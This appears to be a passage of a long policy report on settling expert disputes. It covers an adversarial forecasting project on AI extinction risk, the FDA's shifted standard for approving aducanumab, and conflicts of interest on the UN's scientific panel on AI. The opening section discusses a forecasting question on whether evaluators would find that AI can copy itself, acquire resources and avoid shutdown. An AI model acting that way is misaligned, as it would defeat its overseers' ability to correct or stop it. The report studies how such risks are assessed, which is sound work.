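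The question with the most potential to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. Yet for the median pair, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, the expected gap after learning the answer was still about 21.5 points.

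For the same pair, even this agreement depends on what METR finds. If METR found nothing, the concerned participant would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. If it did find these abilities, she would become much more worried, her sceptical partner's view would hardly change, and the gap would grow to about 30. A government that waited for such a finding to produce consensus could therefore end up with experts who disagree more.

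Other questions divided the groups because they trusted different people. Each group's most informative question about events up to 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Similarly, people who had already decided that a panel's members belonged to the other side might learn little from its verdict.

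Participants disagreed about whether some evidence would point to higher or lower risk. Ten said a year of world economic growth above 15% would raise the risk from AI, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

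These forecasts were made in the spring of 2023. Most of the questions cannot resolve to "no" until 2030, and the one on economic growth runs to 2070. Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. Its superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its AI experts expected it in 2030. Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, but this is little evidence of who is right about extinction, because people in the tournament often agreed about the near future of AI and still disagreed about catastrophe.

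The institute has kept looking for better questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to link possible events in simple networks, so that each forecast depended on earlier ones. The journal version of the 2023 project is Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### Who speaks for each side?

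As a safeguard, the method has two strengths. It makes each side say what evidence it would accept, which the CIA's analysts and Team B never did in their argument over Soviet intentions. And if each side chooses its own representatives, neither can fill the other's seats with weak or friendly opponents. Cogitate came close to this by involving both Tononi and Dehaene, so nobody could easily claim that a theory had lost because its defenders did not understand it.

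The forecasting project was further from it, because the institute picked both teams and the funder's staff recommended people for one of them. Nothing suggests this was meant to skew the result, and people who worry about AI are a sensible source of names for the worried side. But in a dispute with money at stake, the same arrangement would let a developer pay for the exercise and suggest the critics it would rather face. Critics could protect themselves by choosing their own team, but someone would first have to decide which organisations counted as critics.

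Both projects also depended on people willing to take part. The institute looked for collaborative participants, and Kahneman and Hertwig cared enough about settling their argument to run three experiments. Tononi and Dehaene had reputations to lose, but neither ran a company whose future depended on the answer. These cases therefore show how the method works among opponents who accept the need for a test, but provide little evidence about how it would work with someone who hoped to avoid one.

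### The participant who gains from deadlock

A deadlock leaves the default in place, whether that is a ban or the freedom to release a system, so whoever benefits from the default has a reason to avoid a test.

Suppose such a party thinks it would lose a fair test with probability *p*. It is certain to keep the default if it refuses the test, but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p* if it agrees. Refusing is therefore better for it whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is almost sure it is right.

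A rule that penalises refusal changes this. If a party that refuses loses the default with probability *r*, it does better to agree whenever *p* is smaller than *r*. At *r* = 50%, a developer that sees a 10% chance of failing will take the test, while one that sees an 80% chance will still refuse. If the penalty is known and credible, the decision-maker can also infer something from a refusal about what the party expects the test to find. This calculation omits other reasons for refusing, such as protecting trade secrets or objecting to a badly designed test, so the rule would need to include a way to consider them.

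A party can also agree to take part and then stall by asking for a standard of proof that no experiment could meet or by demanding one more study after every disappointing result. Mellers and colleagues' rules prevent much of this by limiting each side to one further experiment, setting deadlines, and letting the arbiter publish without a side that walks out. But these measures take effect only after both sides have agreed on a first study and an arbiter, so a party that wants delay can stall before then.

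An official body could close the gap by setting a deadline for agreeing on the terms as well. If the sides missed it, each could submit a complete test, and the arbiter would have to choose one of the two without changing it. An unreasonable proposal would probably lose, so both sides would have a reason to make a moderate one. The arbiter would then become the main target for capture. To make that harder, the body could let each side strike a few names from a published list and then draw the arbiter by lot from the rest. Limiting the number of strikes would stop either side from rejecting every candidate.

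### Is a clearer disagreement any use?

A minister who needed "broad scientific consensus" to lift a ban would get no help from the consortium's refusal to choose a winner, or from two groups of forecasters who finished almost as far apart as they began. But officials often need to know only whether the experts' disagreement affects the decision.

In the forecasting project, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever that chance is at least 1%, either median forecast is reason for a government to adopt it. One sceptic similarly said that the policy response to a 1% chance of such a disaster should be no different from the response to a 25% chance. If a more expensive precaution is worthwhile only above 10%, the disagreement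 matters, and the government has to decide which group to believe or look for more evidence.

The project also suggests that tests for self-copying and resistance to shutdown would be informative to both groups, even if they closed little of the gap between them. The median member of either group would learn nothing about the risk from faster economic growth in the United States by 2030, or from a new law requiring companies to test AI before deploying it. A government that knew this could fund the tests, and would not treat the law's passage as evidence that the risk had changed.

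Much of the disagreement was about timing, which an official would miss if told only that one side feared AI and the other did not. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

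None of this produces a finding that could lift a ban or license a product. A panel could use the results of an adversarial collaboration as evidence, call the opponents as witnesses, and leave the vote to other people, so that neither side could block a verdict by refusing to be persuaded. The panel would also need to decide in advance how much evidence was enough, which the opponents in these two projects never had to do.

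## Fixing the evidence standard in advance: trial registration and the approval of aducanumab

The opponents in those two projects never had to say how much evidence would settle their argument. Researchers who test new drugs have to say this in a plan they publish before they see any data, so that nobody can later present a failed test as a success. The plan for the aducanumab trials bound the company that ran them but not the FDA, which approved the Alzheimer's drug in 2021 based on a different measure from the one the main trials were designed to test.

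### What registration fixes

A complete registration fixes the outcome the researchers will measure, the people they will study, the analysis they will run and the threshold for success. For example, researchers might plan to give 1,600 patients either a drug or a placebo for 18 months, and to count the drug as successful if it improves the average score on a named memory test by more than chance would plausibly explain. A public registry keeps a dated copy of the plan. If the patients' memory is no better but they sleep better, the researchers can still report the improvement in sleep, but readers can see that the drug failed its main test.

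Without a plan, luck has many chances to look like success. Suppose that a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure. If the researchers take 14 independent measures, the chance that at least one of them looks like a success is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

Related measures, such as two memory tests, tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. The researchers need not be dishonest. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists spurious subgroup analyses and failure to publish among the common responses to a disappointing trial, and attributes them to researchers' incentives.

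Registering an analysis specifies in advance how researchers will interpret the data, but not what anyone will do with the results. Some journals go further with registered reports, in which the editors review a study's plan and agree to publish the study before the results exist, though they commit to nothing beyond publication. Chris Chambers, who edits such reports, says on the Center for Open Science website that the format rewards authors for "the most accurate" story instead of "the most beautiful" one.

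A regulator would fix its evidence standard in advance by announcing that it will approve a drug if the drug slows patients' decline by a stated amount in both trials, and reject it otherwise. Registering a drug trial does not require any such promise.

### Does registration change results?

The best-known evidence comes from large heart-disease trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 30 trials of drugs and supplements published before 2000 with 25 published from 2000 onwards. A 1997 law had created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and researchers registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing the results.

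The first two rows below give their main findings. The last two divide the trials in their list by type of outcome, which takes some judgement.

| | Before 2000 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in advance | 0 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Treatment helped on the main outcome | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Same, where the outcome was death, a heart attack or similar | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Same, where it was an intermediate measure such as artery width or blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

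The success rate fell steeply, but this does not prove that registration was the cause. Registration began at the same time for every trial, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Later trials also more often measured illness and death (last two rows), which are harder to change than blood pressure. That shift cannot fully explain the fall, because the success rate also dropped sharply among trials that measured illness and death.

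Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, for example, so the later treatments did not face tougher competition. Their most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, much as before 2000.

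*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found a similar gap in psychology. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports probably suffer less from selective publication, inflated rates of false positives, or both. But researchers chose which format to use, and some may have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted.

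### Registered, then switched

A plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trials' researchers had planned an average of about 14 outcomes per trial. In 58 of the trials, they left out or demoted a planned outcome in the paper, or added a new one, without saying so.

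Only 23 of the 756 discrepancies concerned main outcomes, but that was nearly a quarter of those the researchers had specified. The papers also included 365 undeclared new outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes made the treatments look better. They cite an earlier review that found eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results about half the time.

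All five journals had endorsed guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome if they declare the change and give a reason. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter they received. Checking one trial took one to seven hours, so few ordinary readers would do it, and those who did could not make a journal act.

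### Two trials with opposite results

Aducanumab, made by the American company Biogen, is an antibody that clears plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain. These plaques are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease, but researchers have long disagreed about whether removing them helps patients. Biogen tested the drug in two almost identical trials, studies 301 and 302, with about 1,640 people in each. The main outcome was patients' scores on a standard dementia scale that rates memory and everyday functioning.

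In March 2019, Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials for futility. An independent committee had pooled data from the two trials in a planned interim analysis and forecast that they would probably fail. After more data came in, the results showed that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than patients on placebo in study 302 but not in study 301.

Reopening the question at this point was defensible, because a futility analysis is only a forecast and study 302 had met the outcome Biogen set for it in advance. But study 301 had failed. Companies run two trials partly to guard against luck. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in one trial, it will appear to help in both about once in 1,600 attempts, but in at least one about once in 20. Accepting one success out of two, after planning to require both, therefore makes a useless drug about 80 times more likely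 to pass.

According to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce Committees, FDA officials agreed in June 2019 to analyse the data jointly with Biogen. Over the next year, they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges with the company. Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, thought that study 302 might be "a home run". The agency's statisticians were more sceptical, and after they raised concerns, their colleagues stopped inviting them to the joint meetings.

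Biogen and the FDA jointly looked for reasons why study 301 had failed, such as differences in how fast patients' disease progressed or in how many doses they received. These explanations may be right, but nobody had proposed them before seeing the results, and with enough patient characteristics to choose from, analysts can nearly always find one that differs between a successful trial and a failed one.

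### The committee's four votes

In November 2020, the FDA took the application to its advisory committee on nervous-system drugs. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general, records how the 11 members voted:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is study 302 strong evidence when viewed on its own? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
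| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can study 302 serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The committee had clearly rejected the claim that aducanumab helped patients. It viewed the drug's effect on plaques more favorably, but Dunn had told the members that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". A surrogate is a measure, such as a scan or a blood test, that stands in for the benefit patients care about. So the members had no reason to discuss whether clearing plaques would be enough for approval.

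### Where the standard changed

American law offers two routes to drug approval. For traditional approval, a company must show that its drug benefits patients. Accelerated approval, for serious diseases without good treatments, requires only an effect on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. HHS OIG notes that neither the law nor the FDA specifies how likely that must be.

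Biogen had applied for traditional approval, and the FDA considered the application on that basis for nine months. On 7 April 2021, an internal council of FDA experts viewed the clinical evidence unfavorably. By 26 April, senior officials were meeting to consider accelerated approval, using plaque removal as the surrogate endpoint. Most of them supported it, but the head of the statistics office dissented. The agency told Biogen about the new route on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June.

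The standard therefore changed between 7 and 26 April 2021, when everyone involved already knew that the drug had failed the old standard and that it cleared plaques. Accelerated approval had been on a list of options at the first joint meeting in 2019, but the House committees found no sign that officials had seriously considered it before April 2021. The FDA did not ask the advisory committee or its internal council whether the drug met the new standard.

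The change also contradicted the FDA's published guidance from 2018, in which the agency said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency had not revised this guidance when it approved the drug, or when the House committees reported 18 months later. But guidance does not bind the FDA, so officials could depart from it without breaking any rule.

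### The FDA's case

In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) defended the decision they had helped to make. They agreed with the committee that the clinical results were not convincing on their own. But they argued that the results were "strongly suggestive", that the drug had clearly removed plaques in all three trials, and that the law allows accelerated approval when some doubt remains.

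They also had evidence from outside the aducanumab trials. Across several similar antibodies, greater plaque removal tended to go with slower decline, and the antibodies that had failed to help patients had removed little plaque or none. Some of this evidence, from a trial of the rival drug donanemab, came out in January 2021, two months after the committee met. Finally, Dunn and colleagues argued that delay would harm patients, who would never recover the brain function they lost while waiting. Many patients and relatives had told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier treatment.

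This is a reasonable argument for changing the standard. Its weak point is study 301, in which aducanumab also removed plaques but did not slow patients' decline. RAPS reported that the FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing". Surrogates have misled doctors before. The heart drug torcetrapib looked promising because it improved patients' cholesterol, but *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* cites a trial in which patients who took it with a statin had a 58% higher death rate than those who took the statin alone.

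Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41% of patients who took aducanumab, compared with 10% on placebo, although about three quarters of these cases caused no symptoms.

Later trials partly supported the FDA's view of amyloid. In 2023, the agency gave traditional approval to lecanemab, another plaque-clearing antibody co-developed by Biogen, after a trial confirmed that it benefited patients. The FDA approved donanemab in 2024. A third antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, failed in two trials. These results suggest that an antibody can clear plaques and also benefit patients, but the success of other antibodies does not show that aducanumab works.

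### Resignations, inquiries and withdrawal

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within weeks of the approval, and one called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA had been open about overriding the committee. On the day of the approval, Cavazzoni acknowledged in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the committee had not discussed accelerated approval.

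Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and had told its board that sales might reach $18 billion a year. Several hospitals and insurers declined to use or cover the drug. It earned only $3 million in 2021. In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so the trial will never establish whether the drug helped patients.

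Official inquiries criticised the process more than the decision. An internal FDA review found that the agency should not have written the committee's briefing paper jointly with Biogen while its own staff disagreed about the data, but it considered the earlier collaboration appropriate. The House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities". In reply, the FDA told Fortune (2022) that its job requires frequent contact with companies, and Biogen stood by the integrity of its actions.

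HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, including aducanumab's. The inspectors had deliberately included ten drugs that interviewees had criticised, so the proportion in this sample can't be applied to accelerated approvals in general.

None of the inquiries established that Biogen controlled the verdict, so this was not clearly capture. But the company gained from a change of standard that its closest contacts at the FDA had recommended. A party that wanted to capture a decision could do it without influencing the panel, by persuading officials to change the standard after the panel had voted.

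### Who may amend a standard

A standard that nobody could ever change would be dangerous too, since the people who write it may be mistaken. In research papers, it is enough to declare a change and explain it, as Goldacre and colleagues did when they added two outcomes at the end of their study, because readers can then judge the result for themselves. But an official approval takes effect whether or not readers are persuaded, and the FDA disclosed its change of standard on the day it approved aducanumab, too late for anyone to object.

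The people who decide a pending case should therefore not be able to change its standard on their own. Dunn's office had worked with Biogen for nearly two years when it recommended the new route. A separate body could have ruled on the change, and the advisory committee could have voted on the new question. In a 2022 law, Congress created something like this separate body, a council within the FDA to oversee accelerated approvals. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when a team must consult the council. The FDA did not agree, so its teams can still decide whether to do so.

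Public notice need not take long. If the FDA had published its proposal on 28 April, the day it told Biogen, a 60-day comment period would have ended on 27 June, 20 days after the drug was approved. Another committee meeting might have added some weeks. Such a delay matters to patients with a progressive disease, but it is short compared with the more than eight years that the FDA gave Biogen to complete the confirmatory trial.

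Officials also need a way to tell new knowledge from an excuse for changing the standard. They can ask whether they would have proposed the same change if the pending case had turned out the other way. The donanemab results pass this test because they would have strengthened the case for amyloid whatever happened to aducanumab. But nobody would have looked for a surrogate if the committee had accepted the clinical evidence, so the timing of the change fails it.

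When new knowledge shows that a standard is too strict, the safest course is to apply the amended version only to data that nobody has seen yet. If people would die while waiting for new data, regulators could grant a provisional approval that expires automatically unless the new data support it. Without automatic expiry, a drug can stay approved for years after its confirmatory trial fails. The confirmatory trial of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug meant to prevent premature births, failed in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug kept its approval until 2023.

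New knowledge can also show that a standard is too weak, for instance because it does not test for a danger discovered after it was set. The body should then be able to suspend a pending verdict immediately. It should have to publish its evidence and set an end date for the suspension, or opponents of a product could keep delaying it with repeated suspensions.

An exception can also become the new standard without anyone adopting it. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, although its own review team thought the effect on the surrogate was too small. It then approved three similar drugs with similar effects. A reviewer of one of these drugs doubted that it met the legal test but felt bound by the earlier approvals. A rule on amendments should therefore specify whether each exception applies only to the case at hand.

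### A threshold that nothing could meet

Someone who wanted to prevent an approval could write a standard that no evidence would ever satisfy. This might look like ordinary caution, and it would not require tampering with any results. If a technology were banned until experts found it safe, such a standard would make the ban permanent.

Some impossible standards are easy to spot with arithmetic. Suppose that a rule requires 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million uses. Even if testers never see a failure, they need about three million tests, because a system that fails once in a million uses has a 5% chance of getting through that many without failing:

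(1 − 0.000001)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

They would need about three billion tests to show that the system fails no more than once in a billion uses. No number of tests would satisfy a rule that demands proof that the system will never fail.

A standard can also reject most of the systems it is meant to allow, even if it is possible to meet in principle. In the same example, a system that fails once in two million uses is twice as safe as the rule requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. A system ten times as safe as required would pass 74% of the time. Anyone who proposes a threshold should have to publish this calculation, along with a hypothetical set of test results that would pass. If they cannot describe any such results, the threshold is effectively a ban.

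Drafters can also test the standard on technologies that society has already accepted, checking whether any would have passed on only the evidence available when they were accepted. They should include some that later failed, such as hydroxyprogesterone caproate, because a standard that would have passed those is too weak.

A record of failures does not by itself prove that a standard is impossible to meet. Kaplan and Irvin noted in 2015 that researchers had tried 221 agents against Alzheimer's disease, and that no registered placebo-controlled trial had shown a benefit on its main outcome. Lecanemab later met the FDA's traditional standard, so the standard could be met and the earlier drugs had not been good enough. A company that argued in 2015 that the FDA was asking for the impossible would have been wrong. Small samples are especially misleading. If each new treatment had an 8% chance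 of success, as in the later heart trials, all of the first 25 would fail about 12% of the time.

A standard can be fair even if every earlier technology would have failed it. Biogen could stop selling aducanumab, but a technology that causes a catastrophe may be impossible to recall, which could justify demanding more evidence than society ever has. People who want such a standard should have to say openly that it is unprecedented. Each side could also manipulate the choice of past examples, since a developer would nominate aspirin and an opponent would nominate asbestos. To limit this, each side could name half of the list before anyone works out which examples would pass.

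## The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the United Nations' expert panel on AI and the field's closest counterpart to the IPCC. Neither its founding rules nor its first report, published in July 2026, defines how much agreement among the members amounts to a consensus. By contrast, the FDA departed from a published standard when it approved aducanumab. The panel also has to assess companies that employ some of its members.

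### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 experts are to write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add shorter briefs on topics they choose. The reports should inform policy without prescribing it, and must not cover military AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer.

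According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates. Guterres recommended 40 people, about one applicant in 65.

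The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

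The complaint about transparency has some merit. The resolution required Guterres to publish his criteria, but not to explain why he preferred one qualified applicant to another. He also had to give the Assembly a list of exactly 40 names for the panel's 40 seats, so governments had no alternatives. Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, but the Assembly voted on all 40 appointments together. The US National Academies, by contrast, give the public 20 days to object to individual names.

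The resolution required Guterres to consider balance across geography, gender, discipline and countries' levels of technological development, and to pick no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Most are computer scientists, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists a philosopher, a space physicist, a journalist and a specialist in children's rights.

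Members' nationalities don't always match where they work. Eight of the 40 hold posts at US universities, although the UN lists only two as American. The Iranian member, for example, teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and the Senegalese and Latvian members teach at Princeton. The panel is therefore less geographically diverse than its list of countries suggests, though this isn't a fault in the selection, since good researchers often move abroad.

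The resolution does not require a balance of views on how dangerous AI is, or limit the number of members from industry. The cap of two members per affiliation would stop Google from taking three seats, but 20 companies with two members each could fill all 40 seats.

### Company employees and committed scientists

According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Another panel member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and another co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Several of the academics on the panel have also founded smaller businesses.

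Under the IPCC's policy, a person has a potential conflict of interest if a reasonable person could question their objectivity. A senior job at a company that builds advanced AI easily meets that test. Guterres told reporters that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript. They have accepted that role, but a member who serves in a personal capacity still draws a salary from her employer.

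The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a core committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have excluded the six panel members with industry ties from the core committee, along with their knowledge of how companies train and test AI systems. A narrower rule could keep them on the panel but require them to step aside when it discusses their employers' products. Pham-Kanter's findings on FDA committee members tied to a single company support this narrower rule.

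The choice of Yoshua Bengio as one of the panel's two co-chairs raises a different problem, that of bias, because he is among the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, criticises the panel's report for leaving out the people who create the technology, and draws attention to Bengio's "existential risk advocacy". The remedy for such a bias is to include people who disagree. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist known for her work on press freedom and the integrity of information. Her expertise differs from Bengio's, but that does not mean she disagrees with him about whether AI might escape control.

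Bengio would also need to declare professional interests under the IPCC's rules, because its disclosure form covers positions at nonprofits and he is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. If LawZero's donors give because they fear losing control of AI, a report that emphasised this danger could help LawZero raise money. This interest is much less direct than owning shares in a developer, and it is not evidence that money shaped his opinions. But a rule covering only company employees would miss some of the interests that matter.

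### What members disclose, and to whom

The resolution requires every candidate to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when applying, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment. The requirement covers financial, professional and personal interests. As written, it is broader than the IPCC's rule, which requires people to report only significant and relevant interests.

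However, the resolution does not say who should read the disclosures, which interests would disqualify a candidate, when a member should step aside or whether the public may see any of this. In July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden pointed out that the panel's report contained no declarations of individual members' interests (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The UN does not appear to have announced new disclosure rules since.

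Other bodies differ in how much they let outsiders see. The descriptions of the European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization below come from Tucker and colleagues.

| Body | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each member's disclosure form, in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Members' interests, ahead of meetings and reports |
| FDA drug committees | Waivers for members with a direct financial interest |
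| IPCC | Only the conflicts it has decided to tolerate, with its reasons |
| UN panel on AI | No individual declarations in its July 2026 report |

The IPCC publishes little about its authors' interests but has a detailed procedure for reviewing them. Officials check each author's disclosure form before the author starts work, and authors must report any changes every year. A standing committee hears difficult cases, and its members may not rule on their own cases. The IPCC keeps the forms for five years after an assessment cycle ends and then destroys them.

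A public database of experts' interests lets a journalist discover that an expert advises a company, but someone still has to decide whether the expert should be recused. The IPCC has a committee to make that decision, though outsiders cannot check that it applies the same test to everyone. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have both published declarations and a standing committee that can apply recusal rules. This need not involve the repeated paperwork that FDA advisers complained about, because the panel's 40 members serve for three years and could each submit one form and report any changes.

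Even if members disclosed their interests, the panel could still informally consult outside experts, whom the resolution does not require to disclose theirs. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, says that several members of its community contributed to the July report. This was not improper, but readers cannot easily tell who helped or what interests they had. The IPCC's policy also covers its review editors and technical support staff.

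### The donors

The Assembly told Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. When a reporter asked in February how an organisation short of money would pay for it, Guterres said he had no doubt that it would find funding.

The report names as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They found no amounts or conditions, and no breakdown between money and help in kind. The resolution calls for contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names arguably falls short of that, because readers can't tell whether a donor paid for a few flights or half of the panel's costs. The resolution would also allow an AI developer to contribute.

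Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. They also say that the missing details are "not evidence of capture". One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are not simply hostile to the panel.

Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation on 25 September in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published by the British news outlet Byline Times. Ahmed claims that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that it has assessed. Other news organisations do not appear to have confirmed this.

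According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that word alone does not show what the UN conceded. The resolution uses "conflicts of interest" for anything a candidate must declare, so an official could acknowledge conflicts merely by confirming that some members had declared them.

The seriousness of any tie would depend on whether it is current, how much money is involved and whether the donor stands to gain. A philanthropist who donated to OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit may own none of it today, while an investor in Anthropic would profit if its value rose. A member whose laboratory received a grant from that investor would have to report it on the IPCC's form, which covers support from any organisation with an interest in the subject. Published declarations would let readers check much of the allegation. If it is correct, it would show that donors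 had a way to influence the panel, but showing that they had used it would require further evidence.

### A consensus without a count

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. According to the report, the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues object that the report downplays these disagreements. They expect 40 experts from so many disciplines and regions to disagree, and want the panel to set out the competing positions and the strength of the evidence for each.

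Like the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the report gives no number for "broad". Oweke explains that governments passed a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel. At the IPCC, all the member states meet to decide the rules on conflicts, drafting and approval. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write these rules themselves, so at most five people would decide how the other 35 resolve their disagreements.

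The voting rule determines how few members can block a finding. If the panel required three quarters of its 40 members to support a finding, 30 would have to agree and any 11 could block it. The six members from the companies named earlier could not do that alone. If it required nine tenths, five members would be enough. And if the drafters kept rewriting a passage until nobody objected, a single member could weaken it. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but readers could not tell a weakened passage from one that all 40 members had always supported. A right to publish a minority statement, which NIH gave its panellists, would at least let members on the losing side state their disagreement.

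### Developers' own evidence

The panel cannot demand information. It analyses existing research, and much of the research on the most advanced systems comes from the companies that build them. In its report, the panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel still relies heavily on developers' evidence without saying how it corrects for this.

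flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post by a security blogger, traces one example. The report's discussion of dangerous cyber capabilities includes claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model. The blogger found that these claims rest on two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Anthropic may have described its model accurately, but it had a commercial reason to make the model look impressive, and its partner was not a disinterested witness.

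Tucker and colleagues give a weaker example when they criticise the panel's use of an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, the testing organisation that featured in the forecasters' questions about AI risk. METR does not build the models it tests, although it needs developers' cooperation to examine unreleased ones.

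Leaving out developers' evidence would make the panel's reports badly out of date, and the panel describes the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". The panel could instead state beside each important claim who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test, so that readers know which claims depend on a developer's word.

### The brief on OpenAI

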